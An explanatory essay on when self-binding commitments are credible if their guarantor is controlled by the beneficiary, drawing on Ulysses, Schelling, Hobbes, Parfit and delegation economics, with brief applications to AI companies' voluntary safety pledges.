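# When a promise is kept by someone its beneficiary controls: the credibility of self-binding commitments

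## What does it mean for a promise to be kept by someone its beneficiary controls?

A self-binding commitment is a restriction that a party places on its own later choices. A smoker makes one by giving a friend money to keep if he smokes again, and a government makes one by letting an independent central bank set interest rates. Such a commitment usually needs someone to keep it, and the keeper often works for the party it is supposed to restrict. The question of when to believe such a commitment is old, and discussions of it usually begin with the story of Ulysses.

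In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses (the Roman name for Odysseus) sails past the Sirens, whose song draws men to their deaths. The goddess Circe tells him to stop his crew's ears with wax. If he wants to hear the song, the men should tie him to the mast, and if he begs them to let him go, they should add more rope. Ulysses passes these instructions on to the crew. When the singing starts, he longs to stay and signals with his eyebrows for the men to untie him. They row on, and two of them tighten the ropes. The crew frees him once the ship is out of earshot.

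### Why the crew should disobey

The crew takes its orders from Ulysses, and he has now given it two that conflict. Ordinarily, a later order replaces an earlier one. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) says he often asks his graduate students in international relations, "how do the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust?"

In *Political Treatise*, the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza argues that Ulysses' crew obeyed him by refusing to untie him, since they were carrying out his earlier command. (Spinoza adds to Homer's story that Ulysses threatened the crew and thanked them afterwards.) Judges likewise obey a king when they follow his standing instruction to ignore any royal order that breaks the law. The argument works for someone who already accepts that the first order outranks the second, but it gives no reason for the ranking. Spinoza seems to have noticed this gap. He goes on to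 say that showing what ought to happen is not enough, and he relies on the anger of an armed population to keep a king within his own laws.

Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, gave a more practical answer from economics. He considered a friend who asks us in advance to stop him drinking too much and then, drunk, tells us to ignore the request. He observed that we usually side with the earlier self because we will have to explain ourselves to him tomorrow. Ulysses's crew is in the same position, because when the song ends they will again be commanded by the man who gave the first order. If the enchantment were permanent, they would answer to the enchanted Ulysses for the rest of the voyage and would have much less reason to hold out. Schelling thought some cases were harder, because sometimes both selves have a fair claim to be the real person and the helper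 is simply taking sides.

The crew's own interests matter too. Rowing past the Sirens was easy for the men because the wax spared them the temptation. Later in the same book, Ulysses makes them swear a great oath not to touch the cattle of the sun god Helios. Contrary winds trap them on the god's island for a month, and they keep the oath until the grain and wine run out and they grow hungry. Eurylochus, who had helped to tighten the ropes, then persuades the others that starvation is the worst of deaths, and they slaughter the best of the herd while Ulysses is asleep. They broke the oath because keeping it had become too hard, even though nobody had countermanded the order.

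In the story, the crew is the guarantor, the person or body that makes a commitment or has the job of keeping it. Ulysses is the controller, the party that appoints, pays, instructs or can remove the guarantor, and whose interests the guarantor serves. If the crew treated his signal as an order, he would also have the power of release, which is the ability to cancel a commitment without anyone else's consent.

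The story has no audience, meaning outsiders who must decide whether to believe the commitment. Only Ulysses needs to trust the crew. But suppose a merchant had put cargo aboard because Ulysses promised him that the ship would not stop at the island. The merchant would be an audience, because he would have to decide whether the crew would hold out against their own captain.

### Commitments to oneself and commitments to outsiders

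The ropes protect Ulysses from his own later wishes. A company's safety pledge instead benefits customers, neighbours or the general public, and the company may do better by breaking it. In 2023, for example, the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 leading AI companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) lists them, including protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), paying outsiders to report security flaws, and reporting publicly on what the systems can do. A company that signs such a list wants governments and the public to believe it will keep these commitments.

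The line between the two is sometimes blurred. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) credits the historian Jens Arup Seip with changing his mind about constitutions. Seip held that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that constitutions are essentially acts of self-binding. He points out that Ulysses constrained others too, by putting wax in his rowers' ears. Similarly, founders who write a safety pledge into a company's charter may be restraining the next decade's managers more than themselves.

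Control over the guarantor makes some promises easier to believe and others harder. If a watchman promises the landowner who employs him that he will patrol every night, she has good reason to believe him, since she can check on him and sack him. If he promises the neighbours that her dogs will stay chained, they have much less reason to believe him, since she can tell him to let the dogs loose and replace him if he refuses. Ulysses's authority over his crew has both effects at different times. Before the Sirens sing, it gives him reason to count on the crew to keep him tied to the mast, but during the song it could get him killed, because he could use it to order his release.

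So it matters who holds the power of release, and what that party will want when the time comes. Schelling (1980) worked this out for bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. Someone who makes a threat must not let the other side cancel it, because the other side would do so at once. The recipient of a promise can safely hold the power to cancel it, because he would lose by using it. A promise is at risk when that power belongs to a party that will be better off, at the crucial moment, if the promise is not kept. Ulysses is in that position while the Sirens are singing, and so is a company when its safety pledge becomes expensive.

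The real cases that test these ideas are governments that appoint their central bankers, people who ask for help with self-control from someone they could overrule, boards elected by shareholders, inspectors paid by those they inspect, and AI companies that choose the members of their own safety committees.

### A bond of 12

A numerical example illustrates the difficulty with promises to outsiders. A firm sells a product that may turn out to be faulty and announces that it will withdraw the product if a fault appears. The firm earns 15 from sales if buyers believe the announcement and 0 if they don't, because then they buy nothing. Withdrawal costs 10. Suppose that a fault appears, no court will enforce the announcement, and the firm does not expect to deal with these buyers again.

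Before any sales, the firm prefers selling the product and later withdrawing it, which leaves 15 − 10 = 5, to selling nothing, which leaves 0. Once the fault comes to light, the firm already has the 15 and is choosing between paying 10 to withdraw the product and paying nothing to leave it on sale, so it leaves it on sale. This is time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that is best today is no longer best when the time comes to act. A promise is credible if its maker would still find it best to carry out when the time comes, and buyers can work out in advance that this one is not. They therefore don't buy, and the firm ends up with 0 instead of 5.

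Time inconsistency can also arise within one person. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, studied a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of spending over time and cares less about a pleasure the further off it is. He showed that she will always stick to her original plan only if the weight she gives to a pleasure t years away is λ(t) = k^t for some constant k, so that each extra year of delay shrinks the weight by the same proportion. The importance of 1957 relative to 1958 is then the same to her in 1956 as it is when 1957 arrives. With any other weighting, she will tend to revise the plan as the dates come closer, even though nothing has surprised her. The firm's problem is different because it wants money throughout, and the only change is that it has already made the sales.

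Strotz's consumer can plan only what she knows she will carry out, or she can precommit, either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty for her future self. The firm can arrange a penalty too. It deposits a bond of 12 with a third party, who will return the money if the firm withdraws a faulty product and pay it to the buyers if the firm does not. When the fault appears, withdrawing the product costs the firm 10 and leaving it on sale would cost the firm its bond of 12, so it withdraws the product. Buyers can foresee this, so they buy. The firm recovers its bond and finishes with 5. Any bond above 10 would have worked, and the buyers don't have to judge the firm's character.

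The firm makes 0 without the bond and 5 with it, so it would gain by paying a third party any fee below 5 to bind it. The bond is worth even more when faults are rare. With a one-in-five chance of a fault, the expected cost of withdrawal is 2, and the firm makes 13 on average. But rarity doesn't make a bare announcement more credible, because the firm still saves 10 by breaking its word whenever a fault occurs.

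Schelling found the same logic in company law, where textbooks list a "right" to be sued among the privileges of corporations. This right lets a company borrow money or sign a contract with someone it might damage, though it looks like a liability afterwards. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a later note on how he came to the idea of commitment, Schelling quotes his own summary that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

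The bond works only if the firm does not control it. If the firm may ask for its 12 back at any time, it will do so when the fault appears, leave the product on sale and keep the 15 as well. Buyers foresee this, so the bond makes the announcement no more credible. The result is the same if the third party is really an employee who would lose the job by refusing. Even an independent third party might consider an offer to return the bond quietly, since this would save the firm 10 and the firm could share the saving. Schelling noticed a similar problem in a bargaining scheme of his own, and imagined specialist institutions whose success would depend on a reputation for never renegotiating. It also helps that the buyers collect if the firm defaults, because they then have a reason to complain. Schelling's example of a rule without an interested enforcer was a man's vow to do twenty push-ups before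 breakfast.

Somebody also has to decide when the bond is forfeited. Schelling recommended leaving as little discretion as possible in carrying out a threat, because when the moment comes both sides will want a way out. This is hard to do with safety pledges, since whether a product is faulty, or an AI system too dangerous to release, is partly a matter of judgement. A company therefore appoints a panel to judge. If it can replace the panel's members overnight, it still controls whether it loses the bond.

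One response is to take people out of the arrangement. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that would let users of AI hardware commit it to a set of rules for a fixed period. Even the user could not revoke the rules during that time, and the device could show other parties that the commitment was in place. Users could also promise to renew the commitment some time before it expired, so that a failure to renew would warn the others.

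Irrevocable commitments have drawbacks, and Strotz thought uncertainty was the main reason people don't make more of them. Schelling imagined a smoker who has arranged to forfeit money if anyone catches him smoking, and who then learns that he is terminally ill, or that a harmless tobacco has come on the market. A human guarantor could see that the reason for the rule no longer held and let him off, but the smoker could also pressure the guarantor to do so when the reason still held.

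A firm that can recall its own bond is in much the same position as a person who makes a promise to himself. The law does not enforce such promises, as Schelling pointed out, because the recipient of a promise can always release the giver, and here they are the same person. Rosati, in *The Importance of Self-Promises*, reports the similar philosophical objection that someone who can release herself at will was never really bound. Hobbes argued much the same in the seventeenth century.

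## Can anyone be bound by a promise they can cancel?

Hobbes was thinking about rulers, not private promises. In chapter 26 of *Leviathan* (1651), he considers whether a sovereign, meaning the person or assembly with supreme power in a state, has to obey the state's own laws. He decides that it doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* quotes the passage, and in steps the argument goes like this:

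1. Whoever can make a law can also repeal it.
2. The sovereign makes the laws, so he can repeal any law that troubles him whenever he likes.
3. Anyone who can free himself whenever he likes is free already.
4. So the sovereign is not subject to his own laws, even before he repeals them.

Hobbes wrote of the sovereign that "he that is bound to himself only is not bound". The same reasoning applies to anyone who can release himself from his own commitment, including a firm that can ask for its bond back.

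Three centuries later the philosopher Marcus Singer (1959) used the same thought to argue that nobody has moral duties to himself. He had three premises:

1. If A has a duty to B, then B has a right against A.
2. If B has a right against A, then B can give it up and release A from the duty.
3. Nobody can release himself from a duty.

Now suppose A and B are the same woman, and she owes herself $5. If she has this duty, she also has a right against herself, and she can release herself from the duty by giving up that right. But nobody can release herself from a duty, so she never owed the money. Singer allowed that people can have duties about how they treat themselves. For example, if she promises a friend to stop smoking, she owes it to the friend to stop. But he thought a promise to herself could only express determination.

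### Rights that nobody can give up

Kant noticed the same contradiction in the 1790s, and his followers usually escape it by separating two kinds of duty. Some duties concern what a person does, such as a customer's debt to a shopkeeper, who can sue for it or write it off. Others concern what a person cares about, such as the duty to love one's neighbours because they matter. Nobody can waive such a duty, since the neighbours can't stop mattering at will. If all duties to oneself are like this, people can have them but can't cancel them. Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, thinks this concedes too much to Singer. On his account, a duty is something others may demand or enforce, and nobody can enforce good motives.

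A narrower reply is that some rights are too important to give up. Kanygina's *Duties to Oneself and Their Alleged Incoherence* (2021) attributes a version of this reply to Alison Hills, who appeals to inalienable rights. Muñoz suggests that killing or torturing someone for fun would wrong him even if he consented, and that a similar limit might apply to what people do to themselves, but he admits he has no theory of why such duties cannot be waived. This reply helps little with ordinary promises, because nobody thinks a lender's right to get $5 back is inalienable.

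Daniel Kading, an early critic of Singer, found cases where someone has an ordinary right but can't waive it. The person who received the promise may have died, promised not to release the other party, or given the right of release to a third person. Muñoz objects that these cases don't help defend duties to oneself, since no one can break a promise to himself after he has died.

Kading's cases are more useful, though, for promises that involve a guarantor. If a promisee promises the promisor that she won't release him, her promise is weak, because he can release her from it and she can then release him from his. Giving the right of release to a third person works better, provided that the promisee can't simply take it back.

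### Bound until released

The other replies accept that people can release themselves but deny that this makes the duty unreal. The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought Hobbes was wrong to infer that someone who can free himself is already free. Suppose a king bans everyone, including himself, from hunting in a forest. If he hunts on Monday and repeals the ban on Tuesday, he still broke the law on Monday. Cohen did grant Hobbes that a king who can repeal the ban has no business complaining about it.

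Rosati defends promises to oneself in the same way. If a friend could release you from a promise whenever she liked, you would still be bound by it until she did. So a person who makes a promise to herself is bound until she releases herself. Rosati thinks the harder problem is telling release from breach. If someone promises herself that she will go running every morning and then stays in bed, she might have cancelled the promise or broken it, and the two look alike from the outside.

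Muñoz tested Hobbes's maxim, "He is free, that can be free when he will", by translating it into deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. If ◊p means "p is permissible", the maxim becomes

◊◊p → ◊p

In words, if it is permissible to make something permissible, then it is permissible already. In Muñoz's counterexample, you may ask your neighbour Carol whether you can borrow her bicycle, and if she agrees, you may ride it to work. It doesn't follow that you may take it without asking. The formula therefore fails, and Hobbes's maxim is not a truth of logic. But in this example the permission comes from Carol, and a promise to oneself involves no second person like her.

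Muñoz recognizes that logic doesn't settle the matter, and he concedes that a duty you can waive whenever you like gives you no reason to do what it requires. If you have a waivable duty to yourself not to drink poison, it counts only against drinking the poison without waiving the duty first. He compares this with a promise to drive a friend home from the airport, when you know she would gladly let you off if you phoned. You do have a duty to her, but it gives you a reason only not to leave her standing there without a call. Muñoz bases this on a principle he calls Stability, under which a fact can't be a reason for you to do something if its force depends on your doing it.

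This friend is in the position of an easygoing controller. Suppose one of her colleagues hopes for a seat in the same car. Hearing about the promise should not reassure him much, because two other people could end it with one phone call, without asking him.

Schaab, in *Binding Oneself*, thinks Muñoz concedes too much. The driver's duty to go to the airport vanishes only if he phones first, not whenever he fails to turn up, so it passes the Stability test after all. Schaab also argues that duties have to give reasons, because otherwise blame makes no sense. In his example, the painter Francis finishes his masterpiece, his brother ridicules it, and Francis destroys it to win his brother's approval, then blames himself. If destroying the painting automatically cancelled his duty not to destroy it, he would have nothing to blame himself for.

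So release has to take more than doing the forbidden thing. Kanygina proposes that it works only if it is autonomous, meaning that the person endorses it on reflection. She compares a medical student who injects himself with an experimental drug out of bravado with a leading scientist, close to a breakthrough, who weighs the risks and injects herself with the same drug. The scientist has released herself from her duty not to cause herself needless harm, while the student has broken his. The idea comes from ordinary consent, which doesn't count if the person giving it is drunk or confused. Schaab proposes that release must come from the right role. An academic who owes it to himself as a philosopher to finish a paper can't cancel that duty just because he wants to play video games, since he doesn't have that wish as a philosopher.

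Paul Schofield, who rejects waivable duties to oneself, compares a person under such a duty to a detainee who holds the keys to her own handcuffs. Schaab replies that the detainee is still restrained to some extent, and that such duties are harder to waive than the comparison suggests.

This seems right as an account of conscience, since people do know the difference between reconsidering a resolution and giving in. But it gives an outsider little assurance, because the person who wants to get out of the promise also judges whether his reasons are good enough. A cold calculation that the promise has become too burdensome could easily pass Kanygina's test. Hobbes was probably wrong that a self-releasable promise creates no obligation, but his view is close to right as a guide to how far anyone else should rely on one.

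Rosati thinks self-promises matter because they help people have effective authority over themselves. She doesn't claim that they reassure others. Someone who promises herself to give up drinking stakes some of her self-respect on doing so, and that may get her through an evening when an intention alone would not.

### Duties to a later self

Schofield's own solution is to divide a life by time. A person's interests and aims change, so she sees the same action from different perspectives at different ages. A woman who is ill from smoking at sixty could fairly demand that her twenty-year-old self not smoke. At twenty she therefore has a duty not to smoke, and she can't waive it because she could release herself only from the perspective she will have at sixty.

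However, people often harm their later selves for good reasons. Muñoz's example is having crooked wisdom teeth out. In Kanygina's example, an operation now would cause 100 units of pain, and skipping it would cause 600 units of chronic pain over the rest of your life. Suppose that ten later perspectives would share this pain, at 60 units each. If we add up the pain, the operation is obviously worth it. But Schofield wants us to take the separateness of perspectives seriously, as we do with separate people. If we compare perspectives one pair at a time, the present self has the strongest complaint, because it objects to 100 units and no later self objects to more than 60. Having the operation would then be generous at most, though it seems simply sensible.

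Schofield answers that he leaves open how much harm we may do to our later selves. Schaab replies that if we may do them more harm than we may do strangers, Schofield needs to explain why, since he has said that the two relations are alike.

Schaab also doubts that the time between your present and future selves matters. If your future self could travel back and release you from a duty, the duty would be no less real, since other people can release us from duties too. The same is true if she could release you by telepathy. But then the release would be a thought in your own head that has to come from a particular point of view, and a role you occupy today, such as being a philosopher, can supply a point of view just as well. If this is right, the important question is who is entitled to grant the release.

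### The Russian nobleman and his wife

In the best-known case of this kind, from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him and that, if he loses them, she should regard the man making the request "only as his corrupted later self". She promises. In middle age, after his ideals have faded, he asks her to revoke the document and says that he releases her from her promise.

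The wife is the guarantor and her husband is the controller. She can't revoke the document on her own, but she can veto its revocation, and he is trying to talk her out of doing so.

Parfit starts from the ordinary view that someone of sound mind can always release another person from a promise made to him, whatever the promise was. This view counts against the Russian's wife. Parfit compares a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary. If the general then orders a retreat, the troops should retreat. Parfit allows an exception when something clouds a person's judgement, as with an addict begging for cigarettes or Odysseus listening to the Sirens. But the middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly and has changed his mind.

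Parfit concludes that if the wife is still bound, it must be because she made her promise to somebody else. He holds that a person's identity over time consists in connections such as memory, intention and character, which can be stronger or weaker. So she may reasonably see her husband's loss of his ideals as one self replacing another. In that case, consenting would wrong the young man she married. It would be like breaking a promise to a dead friend to look after his children. The middle-aged man can't release her because she didn't make the promise to him.

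The young man could have released her while he still held his ideals, for example if he had learned that the peasants would prefer a different estate. Once he loses those ideals, nobody can release her, because the self to whom she made the promise no longer exists.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that if promises belong to selves, and one self can't bind another, then the young socialist had no right to sign away land that a later self would inherit. The wife has also changed over the twenty or so years since the promise, and Parfit says in the same book as the example that he remembers very little of his own life twenty years earlier. If she has become a new self too, she isn't bound by a promise that someone else made. If both of them have changed only in part, she keeps some of her obligation and he keeps some of his right to cancel it. Beck adds that if the young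 man is as good as dead, she is his widow, not the wife whose consent the document requires.

The joke about the widow isn't decisive, but the point about the inheritance is serious. Parfit thinks the wife might betray the young man by consenting, though he concedes some force to the objection that a person can commit only his present self. Schofield sides with the older man and uses the same story to illustrate the wrong of hampering one's own future choices. In his view, the young man wronged his older self by asking his wife to refuse.

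All three focus on the couple, but the peasants have the most at stake. The husband can claim the power to cancel his wife's promise because she made it to him. Had she instead promised the peasants that she would never consent, only they could have released her, and they would have lost the land by doing so. She could then have refused her husband without a theory of personal identity.

Whether she would actually hold out is a different question. Unlike Ulysses's crew, she will never again have to answer to the man who gave the first instruction. She has to live with the man who wants his land back, and only her own loyalty would help her refuse him.

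### Whom a constitution binds

Nations also seem to make promises to themselves. Elster opens his chapter on constitutions by noting that many writers, once including himself, see a constitution as a way for a people to protect itself against its own tendency to make unwise decisions. *Constitutions and Constitutionalism* describes his earlier attempt to explain how a democratic people could impose a constitution on itself. He compared a constitutional convention with Ulysses and his crew, a comparison he had taken up in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979).

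Hobbes's argument threatens this picture, because if the people are sovereign, they can undo whatever they have done. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Obligations to Oneself*, Rousseau accepted as a legal maxim that commitments to oneself don't bind. He concluded that each citizen can have duties to the sovereign people, because each is only a part of it, but that the people as a whole can't have obligations to itself. *Constitutions and Constitutionalism* adds another difficulty. Ulysses could simply give an order, but a people can't decide anything together until it has a rule for making decisions, and it can't have used its first rule to choose that rule.

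By the time of *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster had largely accepted Seip's view that people in politics bind only others. This removes much of Hobbes's difficulty, because a rule can bind someone who didn't make it and can't repeal it. In *Legislatures as Constituent Assemblies*, Elster (2009) asked whether legislatures that write constitutions are tying their own hands or tying other people's to give themselves more freedom.

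But Elster's revision raises Beck's objection to the young Russian on a larger scale. A promise gets its authority from the person who makes it, and most people living under a constitution didn't make it. Founders may well succeed in binding others, but they can't justify doing so by saying that everyone promised.

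## Can hiring an agent make a threat or promise believable?

Founders who write a constitution restrict their successors, but someone who wants to restrict only his own next move can let another person make it. This is delegation, in which a person, whom economists call the principal, hands a decision to an agent whose instructions or incentives differ from his own. The principal is the controller, and the agent is the guarantor.

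Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes two ways an agent can hold a position that the principal could not. One is to give the agent instructions that are hard to change. Suppose a company wants a house that is worth $20,000 to it. Its directors authorize a buyer to pay at most $16,000, and they can't meet again for several months. A seller who knows this can take $16,000 or lose the sale. The other way is to pick an agent with incentives of its own. After a car accident, an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than the driver can, because it has a reputation to protect in later accidents.

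In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling added some rougher examples. A business that passes its unpaid bills to a collection agency no longer hears its debtors' pleas. A government that gives authority to a commander whose motives are known can make its enemies expect a response that the government itself might be unwilling to make. Schelling thought the American defence agreement with Nationalist China worked partly this way, because it left the response to someone whose resolve was less in doubt.

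### A move that nobody can take back

Schelling used a small game to show why this works. Player A moves first and chooses left or right. Player B sees A's choice, then chooses up or down. B can also let an agent choose for him, and the agent earns the amounts in the last column.

| A's move, then the answer | A gets | B gets | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, up | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Left, down | 4 | 0 | 1 |
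| Right, up | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Right, down | 5 | 1 | 0 |

If B answers for himself, he will choose up after left, which gives him 5 instead of 0, and down after right, which gives him 1 instead of 0. A can work this out, so she expects 3 from left and 5 from right. She goes right, and B gets 1. B would like to threaten to choose up whatever she does, because she would go left if she believed him, but she has no reason to.

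The agent does better by choosing up in both cases. Once B has irrevocably given his move to the agent, A expects up and goes left, and B gets 5. Schelling noted that B would gain even if he had to pay the agent's earnings himself, since he would keep 5 − 2 = 3.

Hiring an agent makes B's threat believable only if B hands over the move irrevocably. Suppose B is paying the agent's earnings and A goes right anyway. If the agent answers up, B gets nothing and owes the agent 1. If B can take the move back, he will answer down and get 1. A expects this, so she goes right.

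Suppose instead that B can't take the move back, but can still talk to the agent. B offers the agent 1.50 for answering down. The agent earns 1.50 instead of 1, and B loses 0.50 instead of 1, so both prefer the new deal. This is renegotiation, in which the principal and the agent rewrite the contract after others have relied on it. The third party who held the firm's bond was open to the same kind of offer.

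An outsider can also offer money to have a commitment cancelled. In Schelling's essay, a buyer bets a third party $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000 for a house. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, and threaten to sell for $16,000 if he refuses, which would leave the third party with nothing. Schelling suggested betting with many people, so that bringing them all into the negotiation would cost too much.

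Promises work the same way as threats. Instead of posting a bond, the firm with the faulty product could hire a safety officer who earns a large bonus for withdrawing it. This would reassure buyers only if the firm couldn't change her contract once a fault came to light.

### Two owners and their managers

In the 1980s economists used this idea to explain why companies might not try to maximize profit. One example is Vickers's 1985 paper, *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, which opens with firm A thinking of entering a market where firm B has a monopoly. Entry pays only if B doesn't fight, and once A has entered, B makes more money by accommodating it than by fighting. But B would do best if A stayed out, so B's owners may be better off with managers who enjoy a fight, because A would then expect one and stay out.

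Competition over output shows how much this can be worth. Suppose two firms sell the same product, production costs nothing, and the price is 12 minus their total output. Each chooses its output without seeing the other's. If the rival makes q units, a firm that makes x units earns x(12 − q − x), which is highest at

x = (12 − q)/2

When both owners follow this rule, each makes 4 units. The price is 4, and each earns 16.

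Now one owner hires a manager and publishes the manager's contract. The manager's pay rises with the firm's profit plus a bonus of 3 for every unit he sells, and the owner adjusts his basic salary so that his total pay equals the going rate. The profits below leave out this pay because it would be the same without the bonus. The manager acts as if each unit brought in 3 more than its price, so his best output is (15 − q)/2. The rival still follows the old rule. Both rules are satisfied only when the manager makes 6 units and the rival makes 3. The price is then 3, so the first firm earns 18 and the rival earns 9.

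The bonus raises the owner's profit only because the rival expects the manager to produce more and cuts its own output. If the rival had stuck to 4 units, the manager would have made 5.5 and the firm would have earned 13.75, less than the 16 it had before. With a bonus of b per unit, the owner's profit is 16 + 4b/3 − 2b²/9, which is highest at b = 3.

The rival's owner can do the same. When each owner chooses the best bonus given the other's, both pay 2.4 per unit. Each firm then makes 4.8 units, the price falls to 2.4, and each earns 11.52. Each would earn 16 if neither paid a bonus, but an owner who dropped the bonus alone would earn 10.24. Fershtman and Judd (1987) studied a similar contest in which managers' pay depended on profit and sales revenue.

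Agents can also help rivals cooperate. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* treats an agent with irreversible instructions as a way for a player to commit to a strategy, and cites a 1991 result by Fershtman, Judd and Kalai on games played once through delegates. The result is a partial folk theorem, a folk theorem being a proof that a game has a very wide range of possible equilibria. In the example, the equilibria could include each firm making only 3 units and earning 18.

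### When the rival can't see the contract

All these gains depend on the published contract being the real one. Suppose the rival has read about the bonus and settled on 3 units, and the first owner then secretly cancels the bonus. The manager's best output against 3 is (12 − 3)/2 = 4.5, the price is 4.5, and the firm earns 20.25 instead of 18.

A rival that expects this won't produce 3. If it expects 4.5, it will produce 3.75. But the owner's best response to 3.75 is 4.125, and the rival's best response to that is below 4 again. The adjustments get smaller each time, and neither side wants to change its output only when both produce 4. The rival ignores the announcement, and the owner is back to earning 16.

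Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, generalized this. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody could gain by changing only his own. Katz showed that if outsiders can't observe the contracts, a game between agents has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes as the game between their principals. The result assumes it is common knowledge that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent, such as getting him to work hard, and that the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort.

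Katz thought these conditions would typically fail, and that a secret contract could then commit the agent as a side effect. Suppose the owner in the example can't see how hard his manager works, and the manager will slack off without a bonus on each unit. Cancelling the bonus would gain the owner 2.25 from the rival's low output, but he would lose more than that if the manager slacked off, so he keeps the bonus. A rival who knows how firms in the industry pay their managers can guess at the bonus without seeing the contract.

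Critics of strategic delegation had a strong point, because most real contracts are private. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), who studied delegation in a laboratory bargaining game, thought the critics' intuition might be convincing but found the formal analysis less obvious. They cited Fershtman and Kalai (1997), who found conditions under which delegation can affect the outcome of bargaining even when it is unobserved.

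Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, noted that an outsider who can't read an agent's contract can often still see whether he is dealing with an agent. Their example is an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The proposer can keep $5 and offer $1, or keep $1 and offer $5. A responder who plays for herself will accept $1 because it is better than nothing, so the proposer offers $1.

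The responder can hire an agent for, say, $1 in total. A tough contract pays the agent only for rejecting a low offer or accepting a high one, while a weak contract pays him for accepting either. If the proposer can read a tough contract, he makes the high offer, and the responder keeps $4 after paying for the agent.

If the proposer sees the agent but not the contract, he has to guess whether the contract is weak. Let p be the probability that it is. A low offer earns him 5p on average and a high offer earns him 1 for certain, so he makes the low offer if p is more than 1/5. This allows two kinds of equilibrium. In one, the responder doesn't hire anybody, because the proposer would assume that any agent was probably weak. In the other, she hires a tough agent and the proposer expects this.

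Koçkesen and Ok argue that only the second is reasonable. A weak agent would accept the $1 that the responder could have accepted herself, so nobody would pay to hire one. A proposer who faces an agent should therefore conclude that the agent is tough. Game theorists call this forward induction, which means treating someone's earlier choice as evidence of what they plan to do next.

The argument is clever, but it requires the proposer to make a difficult inference about the agent's instructions from the responder's decision to hire one. Koçkesen and Ok mention that an experiment by Cooper and colleagues (1993) found only mixed support for this kind of reasoning, called forward induction. Koçkesen and Ok's model also gives the responder no reason to hire an agent except strategic advantage. If people hire lawyers because they are busy or hate arguing, the proposer can infer much less about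 a lawyer's instructions from the fact that one was hired.

The argument doesn't help the owner in the output example either. A hidden contract can move the players in the ultimatum game from one of its two Nash equilibrium outcomes to the other, but the output game has only one, with 4 units each, so a hidden contract can't change the outcome.

### When the contract can be rewritten

Koçkesen and Ok assume that the responder and her agent can't change their contract once the game has begun. Without this assumption, the tough agent's threat to reject low offers is no longer believable. Suppose the proposer makes a low offer anyway. If the agent rejects it as agreed, he collects his fee and the responder gets nothing. If she instead pays him his fee plus ten cents to accept, he gains ten cents and she gains ninety.

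Gerratana and Koçkesen (2008), in *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts*, explain why hiring an agent changes nothing if the principal and agent can freely rewrite their contract and it can cover everything that happens in the game. This holds even if the original contract was public. An agent changes the outcome only by being ready to do something that the principal won't want him to do when the time comes. At that point, both can always do better by calling off the action and splitting the gain.

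Something therefore has to get in the way of rewriting, and economists have found several things that can.

The principal may not know what the other side did. Gerratana and Koçkesen illustrate this case with an ultimatum game with $3 at stake, where a low offer gives the responder's side $1 and a high offer gives it $2. The agent keeps whatever he gets from the proposer, but he owes the responder $2 if he accepts an offer and 50 cents if he rejects it. After a high offer, he accepts and breaks even. After a low offer, he would lose $1 by accepting and only 50 cents by rejecting, so he rejects.

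When a low offer arrives, the agent and the responder could both gain from a new deal. For example, the agent could accept the offer, pay the responder 80 cents, and keep 20 cents. But an agent who had received the high offer could claim it was low, pay the same 80 cents, and keep $1.20. The responder can't see which offer came in and expects a high one, so she refuses to take less than $2. The proposer knows the agent can't escape his contract, so he makes the high offer.

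The principal's ignorance doesn't always help, though. Their other example can be read as a story about two firms that must adopt the same technical standard to earn anything. Firm 1 chooses first. If both adopt standard L, firm 1 earns 2 and firm 2 earns 1. If both adopt standard R, these earnings are reversed. Firm 2 wants an agent who will choose R whatever firm 1 does, so its contract requires the agent to pay 2 if he picks R and at least 3 if he picks L.

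If firm 1 chooses L anyway, the agent will lose 2. He can instead offer firm 2 a flat payment of 2.50 whichever standard he picks, then pick L and lose only 1.50. Firm 2 can accept without knowing what firm 1 did, because it gets 2.50 instead of 2 either way. Firm 1 foresees this and chooses L. In the ultimatum game, the agent's request for a discount looked suspicious, but here he is offering more money, so firm 2 doesn't need to check his story.

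Private information can also protect a contract from renegotiation. Gerratana and Koçkesen describe a model by Dewatripont (1988), in which a company signs a public contract with its union to deter a competitor. After the competitor has decided whether to enter, the union can propose new terms. By then the company knows something about its business that the union doesn't, which makes it harder for them to agree on a change. The original contract therefore keeps some of its deterrent effect and may keep the competitor out.

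Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), in *Competing Vertical Structures*, studied agents who know more about their own characteristics than their principals do. The principals announce contracts publicly and can then renegotiate them in secret. The announcements can still have an effect in some markets, depending on whether a more aggressive move by one agent makes the other more or less aggressive, and on whether each principal gains or loses directly from what the opposing agent does.

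Gerratana and Koçkesen also cite Bensaid and Gary-Bobo (1993), who found that a contract can bind in some games when the principal and the agent can't transfer money or its equivalent to each other. This fits a judge or an official who can't legally take a payment for changing his mind.

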